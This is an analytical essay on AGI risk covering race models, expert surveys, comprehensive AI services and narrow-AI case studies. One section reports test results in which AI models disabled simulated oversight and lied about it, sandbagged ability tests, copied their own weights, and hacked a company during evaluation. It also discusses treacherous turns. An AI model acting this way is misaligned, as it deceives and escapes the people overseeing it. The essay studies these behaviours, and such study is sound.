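Barrett and Baum were also unsure how the safety measures fit together. They list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If each works half the time, independently of the others, the chance of failure is about 6 per cent (0.5^4) when any one of them is enough, and about 94 per cent when all four are necessary. A precise estimate for each measure is therefore of little use without knowing which case applies.

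The model also covers only one kind of catastrophe. A low result would not mean a low risk of misuse, of a dictator with obedient AI, or of several ordinary systems gradually taking over decisions that people can no longer reverse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a broader weakness of this literature, that its analyses are hard to use for practical decisions such as which safeguards to build first. The six conditions are more useful for identifying where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

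### Why more competitors could mean more danger

The chance that developers neglect safety may depend on how many of them there are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

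The last parameter is enmity, e. When e is 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about d ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team wins only one time in n, so the cut costs it about d ÷ n in extra risk. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

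s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they choose less safety when there are more teams or more enmity between them. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
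|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals' capabilities makes the race to build general AI more dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team knows the others' capabilities, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second team and on the enmity between them. A leader far ahead has time to take every precaution.

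Adding more teams can reduce the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

Fitzgerald and colleagues gave this model as a reason to count AGI projects. It also helps explain why they recorded each project's goals and size. There should be less enmity between projects with similar goals, and a project's size is a rough sign of its capability.

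The total of 72 projects is still a poor value for n. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, but most of the projects were tiny, and competition from them gave DeepMind no reason to skip a safety test. Instead, n should count only the developers close enough to the front to win, perhaps five to ten today. Those developers can see from public benchmarks roughly where their rivals stand. Anthropic reportedly expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which also suggests that at least one of these developers thinks it is in a race.

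The real contest also differs from the model in two ways that make cutting corners on safety less attractive. A company that comes second can still sell its AI, so it loses less than the model assumes. Customers and courts may punish the winner for an accident that falls short of disaster. Companies still have an incentive to cut corners, though, and Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push them to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

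### Misaligned behaviour and misuse so far

In tests, AI systems have already shown several kinds of behaviour that loss of control would involve. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about this. In other experiments, models scored lower on ability tests when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test of its alignment and considered doing badly on purpose. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and parameters.

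Most of these experiments show what a model can do under pressure rather than what it tends to do. Researchers designed the situations to draw out bad behaviour, and telling a model to succeed at all costs is almost telling it to misbehave. The models also usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. But models have become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

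Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, partly because AI agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. The length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would have more than tripled in the year since.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". This is evidence from outside simulations that a developer can temporarily lose control of its models. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take over the world, since a system can break into a company without having a long-term plan or being able to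 resist people once they notice.

The best evidence on misuse comes from computer security. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Criminals and groups linked to governments use general-purpose models in their attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Defenders have to repair a flaw on every computer, because an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. But developers of widely used software can search their own code for flaws before they release it.

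The risk that general AI could concentrate power is harder to test because researchers can't reproduce a seizure of power in a laboratory. The argument for this risk relies on history and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so it may be sound but has the least direct evidence.

### Reasons for doubt

The argument, made by some sceptics, that AGI is too far off to worry about is weaker now than when Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed it in 2020. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Since then AI has come to do much of the work at leading laboratories. Everitt and colleagues point out that even a distant or unlikely danger can justify precautions, just as cities make buildings safe against earthquakes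 that may never come. That argument supports some effort on safety but doesn't establish how much is warranted.

A better objection is that people will notice and correct faults while building the systems. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel replies that a young AI would reveal its bad values long before it could hide them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Baum and colleagues, who call this a "sordid stumble", gave Goertzel's view nine times the weight of Bostrom's in 2017 because the AI of the time was nowhere near able to outwit people.

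The newer experiments partly support both men. Models showed deceptive behaviour early and clumsily, and researchers found it, as Goertzel expected. But the models learned to distinguish tests from real use while they were still worse than people at many things, which he thought unlikely. Early attempts to train this behaviour out have reduced it but not eliminated it. People can correct the faults they find, but they now have less reason to assume they have found them all.

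Goertzel also thinks that teaching an AI human values is difficult but not extraordinarily so. Baum and colleagues add that almost all people have acceptable values, while almost none could take over the world. Even Genghis Khan was at the mercy of his bodyguards. If AI resembles people in this respect, good values may be easier to achieve than great power. LLMs strengthen this argument in one way, because they have learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text. However, a system can describe human values accurately and still act on something else.

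Other sceptics doubt that intelligence alone brings power. Toby Walsh has pointed out that thinking faster is not enough, since a dog that did so would still never beat a decent human chess player. There may also be limits to intelligence, or to how much a system can improve itself. Everitt and colleagues answer with Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, and so do over a thousand years of mental work in a day. But thinking alone would not build a factory or finish a clinical trial, and the slow steps that limit economic growth would also slow an AI's attempt to take over.

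The best reply to the sceptics is that an AI may not have to seize power if people hand it over. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much damage it could do: the importance of the systems it works with, its access to the outside world, and its permission to act, for instance by running code or moving money. A merely competent system in charge of a power grid could do much more damage than a brilliant one with none of these. The sceptics are right that intelligence is not enough, but companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems much of the access and authority they would also need.

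The engineer Eric Drexler raised a related objection, telling Everitt and colleagues that very capable AI need not be an agent with its own goals. A collection of specialised tools could do the work, including AI research, without any part making long-term plans. Bostrom expects developers to build agents anyway because they are so useful, and the industry's investment in agents since 2024 suggests that he was right about the incentive.

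### What researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. They contacted people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. They asked different groups differently worded questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

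| Cause in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

Respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, assuming that it would exist at some point. The median for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was again 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while many others gave almost none. Still, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

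The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, but its median was twice as high. The groups may have differed by chance, or respondents who read the words "inability to control" may have thought of a particular story. Either way, an answer of 5 or 10 per cent is better understood as a sign of serious concern than as a measurement of the risk.

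Only 15 per cent of the people contacted replied, so the results could be biased. If 38 per cent of those who replied gave at least a 10 per cent chance, they made up about 6 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from about 6 to about 91 per cent, depending on what the others thought. There is no reason to expect either extreme, but the survey cannot rule them out.

In a smaller survey from 2025, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read them.

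Forecasters outside AI tend to give lower estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In another study, people already concerned about AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent, while people already sceptical of the risk put it at 0.1 per cent.

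Some of these estimates cover different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction, while the survey by Grace and colleagues also counted permanent disempowerment. Barrett and Baum did not treat loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, so a world run by a benevolent superintelligence could count as a disaster in the survey but not in their model.

Lohn's main complaint is that a single probability does not show how much the person giving it does not know. He proposes rating the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and against one separately, and treating the rest as ignorance. An expert who says 25 per cent might have evidence worth 0.25 for a catastrophe and 0.75 against it, with no ignorance. Another might say 25 per cent with 0.001 for it, 0.003 against it and 0.996 ignorance, because the ratio is still one to three. The first would have good grounds for thinking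 a catastrophe unlikely, while the second would know almost nothing, and a government might reasonably respond to the second by funding more research before doing anything else.

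## Can narrow AI have effects as large?

Narrow AI could in principle change the world as much as general AI, either through one system that matters enormously in a single field or through many systems that together do most of the work people do now. So far, the best narrow systems have had large effects within one science or one medical service, but none has transformed society. The comparison is getting harder because many of today's specialised systems are general-purpose models adapted to one field.

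Baum's statement does not by itself show that most AI research, being narrow, is about things of modest importance.

### Defining AI by its effects

Some writers avoid the question of generality by defining advanced AI by what it does to society. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed definition, which an AI technology can meet in any of three ways:

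- it could do everything that human scientists do, without help, to develop some other technology that drives such a transition;
- it could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, without help and at a similar cost to employing people;
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Meeting the condition about jobs requires either a general system or a very large collection of narrow ones, but the condition about surveillance and weapons can be met without either. Software that could interpret everything a country's cameras and microphones record might let a government end organised opposition permanently, even if it could do little else.

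Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, partly because he saw many routes to it that would not require copying most of what the human brain does. Transformative AI is more likely than AGI because it can be reached by more routes, so his estimate does not apply to AGI.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the existing definitions of transformative AI ambiguous and proposed three levels. All of them require change that is "practically irreversible", meaning no motivated group could undo it. The levels differ in how many parts of life change and how extreme the change is.

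| Level | Change in society | Historical comparison | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by ordinary conversation |
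| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to alter the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most paid work or much of science |

The levels describe how broad an effect is, not whether the AI that causes it is narrow or general. The lowest level is not necessarily the least dangerous. It includes nuclear weapons because they have mostly changed war and diplomacy, but a large nuclear war could kill more people than any event in history. Irreversibility by itself is also a weak sign of importance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which is now very hard to replace but has not had profound effects.

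They found no clear evidence that any single technology had caused a radical transformation on its own. The industrial revolution came from a cluster of technologies that included steam power, factories and railways. AI might produce such a cluster by itself, since the same methods are used to build systems for language, vision and robotics. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) likewise counted AI as transformative if it replaced people in at least half of economically useful work, whether through one broad system or many narrow ones.

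### General ability from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case that narrow systems could have effects as large as those of general AI. Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task and then stops. A translation service, for example, might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given.

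Drexler argues that a collection of such services could eventually do anything an AGI could do, and could keep improving, without containing any single agent that had general abilities or rewrote itself. AI can gradually automate the tasks that people do. AI research consists of such tasks, including designing networks, choosing training settings and testing the results, so AI will gradually automate AI research too. Developing new services will then be one of the services available. A client who needs something that no existing system can do could ask for a new system, and other systems would build and test it.

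He concluded that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value", because people could use AI services to get the same work done with less risk. But he did not think these services were safe, because they could help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build.

If Drexler is right, narrow AI could have every effect that earlier sections attributed to general AI, including very fast economic growth. Which kind matters more would then depend partly on whether a collection of narrow systems counts as narrow AI or as general AI.

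In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that specialised services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that services would stay competitive with unified agents, for several reasons:

- Many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote.
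- People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system that can quickly learn new tasks.
- Somebody has to combine the services. A system that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.
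- Companies would remove people from the process once their decisions no longer improved on the AI's.

### Checking the model against LLMs

Drexler's report came out a month before GPT-2, and the objection about shared faculties has held up best since. Translating a contract, summarising a patient's records and writing a program all require a grasp of language and of the world, and developers have found it cheaper to train one model for all of them. As an invented example, if 1,000 tasks each needed a system that cost $20 million to train from scratch, the total would be $20 billion. Training one general-purpose model for $2 billion and adapting it to each task for $1 million would cost $3 billion in total.

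Even so, much of the picture is still accurate. Companies use the same model in many bounded roles, such as answering customers or reviewing code, and AI now does a good deal of AI research without any single system redesigning itself. But the models in those roles are general-purpose and can do far more than their role requires.

Experiments with teams of agents test the objection about tasks that cannot be divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Agents that worked independently multiplied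 errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

Kim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, a team of agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as much text to do so.

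These teams did badly partly because of how they were designed. The agent that made the plans never received the exact format that the database tools required, and the other agent made only about a quarter of the requested database changes exactly as instructed. A team of people who communicated this poorly would also do badly. The result is therefore good evidence that splitting up a job can hurt performance, but weaker evidence that a better-designed team could not succeed.

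A team of weaker AI agents can sometimes do about as well as a stronger model. In *MonoScale* (2026), ten agents running on a small open model scored 55.15 per cent on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, while GPT-5 scored 54.55 per cent, a difference of one question in 165.

These results suggest that a team of agents can do more than any one of its members on work that splits easily into separate parts, and that a capable single agent is better for work that doesn't. They don't quite test Drexler's model, because the members of these teams were mostly general-purpose models given specialised roles.

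In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on Drexler and argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. They expect businesses to use cheaper specialist agents and pass work between them, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. For a financial report, one agent might gather the news and company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth write the summary. A large enough network might eventually do anything people can do, perhaps with a few people filling in where the software falls short.

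Such a network would be hard to notice, because safety tests usually examine one model at a time and no single agent would have the abilities of the whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many domains that no member could solve alone. A survey of AGI projects would miss a patchwork AGI, because the companies that contributed to it need not have been aiming at AGI.

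### What narrow systems have done

AlphaFold is the strongest example of a scientific benefit from narrow AI. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and their shapes largely determine what they do, but finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes had not yet been published, AlphaFold's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out roughly 190,000 structures in half a century. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

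Comparing 200 million predicted structures with 190,000 laboratory structures overstates the gain, because the predictions vary in reliability and AlphaFold learned from the laboratory structures. AlphaFold removed one slow step in biology but not later ones, such as testing a drug on patients. This is a major achievement, but not yet a transformation on Karnofsky's scale.

The best evidence on narrow AI in medicine comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk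 ones. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number of cancers in each group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

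An earlier analysis found that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial therefore shows that the software finds more cancers at screening, with less work and without more false alarms. The 12 per cent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings has a confidence interval that runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial does not show that the software makes these diagnoses less likely, although ecancer presents the fall as an established result. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it did.

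Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those working without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared among their patients in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have caught, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. It is too early to say how many lives the software will save. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so other hospitals may get different results.

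Recommender systems such as Meta's reach far more people. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily altered its usual algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison may have made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

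A later experiment did find an effect. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days, showing some of them fewer hostile political posts and others more. Feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among those shown fewer, and about two points colder among those shown more. Both experiments changed a few people's feeds while everybody else's stayed the same, so they could not measure how politicians and newspapers behave when they know that an algorithm determines who sees their work. That effect may be larger.

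The harm is clearer in a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in 2019, when programs of this type affected an estimated 200 million people a year. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of the total. When Obermeyer's team and the developer added health to what the program predicted, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

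This program's developers gave it an imperfect substitute for their real aim, which is the same kind of fault that could make a powerful AI dangerous. The program had no general ability, but it did widespread harm because many institutions let it influence the same decision.

### Specialised against general systems

Some of the best direct comparisons between narrow and general AI come from medicine, and their results are mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American doctors compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated OE, a specialised clinical tool, as more accurate, useful and complete than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and its sources as better and easier to check. The paper acknowledges that another recent study found general tools ahead of OE on several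 measures, and that better instructions might have improved the general models' answers.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 LLMs, and general models scored highest. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well above the best medical model. The medical models were much smaller, though, and did well for their size. Med-Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9 per cent, close to the 6.4 per cent of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scores are so low that their closeness is little evidence that a hospital could rely on either model, but a model of Med-Gemma's size can run on a single high-end chip.

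*Medmarks* (2026) separates the effect of specialisation from that of size by comparing medical LLMs with the general models they were built from. The medical versions did better on most of the datasets, so extra medical training helps a model of a given size. A much larger general model can still outperform the specialised one.

The choice of judge may also explain some of the disagreement. Doctors rated the answers in the study that OE won, while *LiveMedBench* uses automated scoring. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* had general-purpose models grade the same answers, and the models often ranked them differently from the doctors and were too confident in their grades.

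Specialised systems have had a much larger lead in reading medical images. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 was right about malignancy in 52.8 per cent of cases from one collection of mammograms, compared with a reported 82.3 per cent for Mammo-CLIP, a specialised model. On another collection, GPT-5 gave the correct standard risk category 36.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for a specialised network. The specialised scores come from separate studies, whose test conditions may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer general models may have closed some of the gap.

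General-purpose models are replacing systems built separately for each language task, and developers are starting to use them to build many of the specialised tools that remain. They have not replaced systems that learn from a special kind of data, such as mammograms, protein structures or the clicks of billions of users. Narrow systems also remain in use because they are cheaper to run. A company that makes trillions of recommendations a day cannot afford to run a large LLM for each one.

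### Attention to AGI and present harms

Some critics think that talk of AGI distracts from the harm AI already does. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models because of their possible risks. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies.

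The way people define the subject gives this some support. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias out of their three levels because they consider it reversible. They say they are not ignoring it, and the choice follows from their definition. But a government that funded only research on irreversible change would have had no reason to pay for Obermeyer's study. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. This only partly supports the critics, because the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms.

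The evidence on public opinion goes against the critics. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The experiments measured opinions just after people read the headlines, so they cannot rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage.

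Lawmakers can also deal with both. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates specific uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was mostly about specific uses, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models without dropping the rest.

The objection is most plausible where resources are fixed. A researcher who spends a year on controlling superintelligence cannot spend that year auditing hospital software, and a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose what they inspect. It is hard to know how much work on AGI risk has displaced other work, because the money for it often comes from donors who might not otherwise have paid for research on bias. The two concerns can also support each other. Drexler argued that if AI speeds up AI research, familiar problems such as crime, unpredictable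 failures and economic disruption become more urgent, because people will have less time to deal with them.

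## Should AI research aim at AGI?

Most AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey did not make AGI their first priority, but most also opposed halting research on it. Supporters of AGI research expect a general system to do far more good than a set of specialised ones. Some critics think AGI is too vague a goal to guide research, while others think it is too dangerous and want governments to ban it. A ban would need a legal distinction between narrow and general AI, which is hard to make now that companies build so many specialised tools from general-purpose models.

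### What researchers said in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 with a report by 24 researchers on the future of the field. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people replied. Of these, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research laboratory. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and other press accounts gave these results:

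- 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first, and 23 per cent the direct pursuit of AGI;
- 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI;
- 82 per cent thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it;
- 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until researchers can make it fully safe.

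TechSpot wrote that "only 23% are focused on directly pursuing AGI", which sounds like a count of people who work on it. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* presents the result as a ranking, in which 77 per cent put acceptable systems "over the direct pursuit of AGI (23%)". Respondents could choose either answer whatever they worked on, so the 23 per cent is not comparable with the shares of papers, money and computing power that go to general systems.

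The question also favoured an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over AGI, since hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance, and a person can want AGI on condition that the balance is acceptable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent (77 + 70 − 100) put AGI second and still opposed a halt. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the report's summary, which calls this a "cautious yet forward-moving approach".

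The 475 respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI. The figures on AGI therefore probably describe only some of the respondents, although several news articles applied them to all 475. People who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views on AGI than the rest.

People can oppose a halt without being confident about safety. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Tech Brew (2025) reports similar caution in another survey of AI researchers, in which four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent said it should.

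### What has happened to the doubt about scaling

The 76 per cent became the survey's most famous number. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went well beyond that finding, because a method can be insufficient by itself and still be part of the solution. TechSpot added, wrongly, that the performance of the best models had "plateaued". Within two years, general-purpose models had nearly solved ARC Prize's puzzle games and helped to resolve many famous problems in mathematics.

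Some of the reasoning behind the doubt looks weaker now too. Of those who answered the AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But the models that now prove theorems are neural networks. Many of their proofs are checked in Lean, which is symbolic, but the ideas come from the network.

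The respondents may still have been right about scaling alone. Developers made the models of 2025 bigger, but they also trained them to reason for longer and gave them tools and ways to keep notes. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, had recommended something like this in IBM's *Beyond big models*: "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". Nobody has tried scaling alone, so its limits remain unknown.

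The panel listed weaknesses including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of past events, and memory is still a clear gap. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, nevertheless argued in Nature that AGI is already here, according to Johnson, writing for the university. They are a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists. A survey from before these results is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

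### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should not have AGI as its single goal, whether or not AGI is achievable. The authors say that talk of AGI worsens six existing problems, which they call traps. They come from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Google.

In the "illusion of consensus", people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. This is the easiest trap to confirm, since LLMs met one definition of AGI in 2023 and still fall well short of others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see harm in hiding the disagreement, not in the disagreement itself. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and those arguments help them adapt the ideas to new circumstances.

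"Supercharging bad science" refers to the effect of a goal so vague that no experiment could count against it. In one example, researchers said a model that linked objects to their visual context showed signs of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled the human ability. Vague goals also make it easy to explore data until something interesting turns up and then present it as confirming a hypothesis.

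The name "generality debt" comes from "technical debt", the programmer's term for shortcuts that cause more work later. A team that calls its tool general can put off deciding what the tool is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data, and succeeding on material that was not in the training data. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who object that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every environment has none. A hospital that buys a mammogram reader can ask how it did on mammograms, but if it buys a general-purpose model, someone has to work out which of the model's thousands of possible uses to test.

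Two more traps concern how people choose goals. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a definition of intelligence as purely technical, although it depends on which abilities people think worth having. OpenAI's definition, for instance, counts economically valuable work, so it gives no weight to caring for a relative without pay. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money rather than merit. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were already available, and researchers chase benchmark records because their careers depend on them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention the decades in which the field wrongly neglected neural networks. But AGI was an unfashionable goal for much of that time, so it too may have been neglected for reasons other than merit.

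The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that too few kinds of people choose the goals. Those left out include the communities that AI affects, experts in other disciplines, and researchers without access to large computers. Even the best research universities have only a fraction of the big companies' computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to spread computing power more evenly over different goals and methods. They have a case, since five companies that aim for AGI or something like it use well over a third of the world's AI computing power, while conference papers remain far more varied.

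Because of these traps, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field have many specific goals and that more communities and disciplines help set them. They also respond to the view that AGI only needs a better definition. In one attempt to provide one, Morris and colleagues separated disagreements about goals from those about risks, and compared their levels of AGI to the levels of automation for cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed. But they think that one unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to help. If the field must have a single goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

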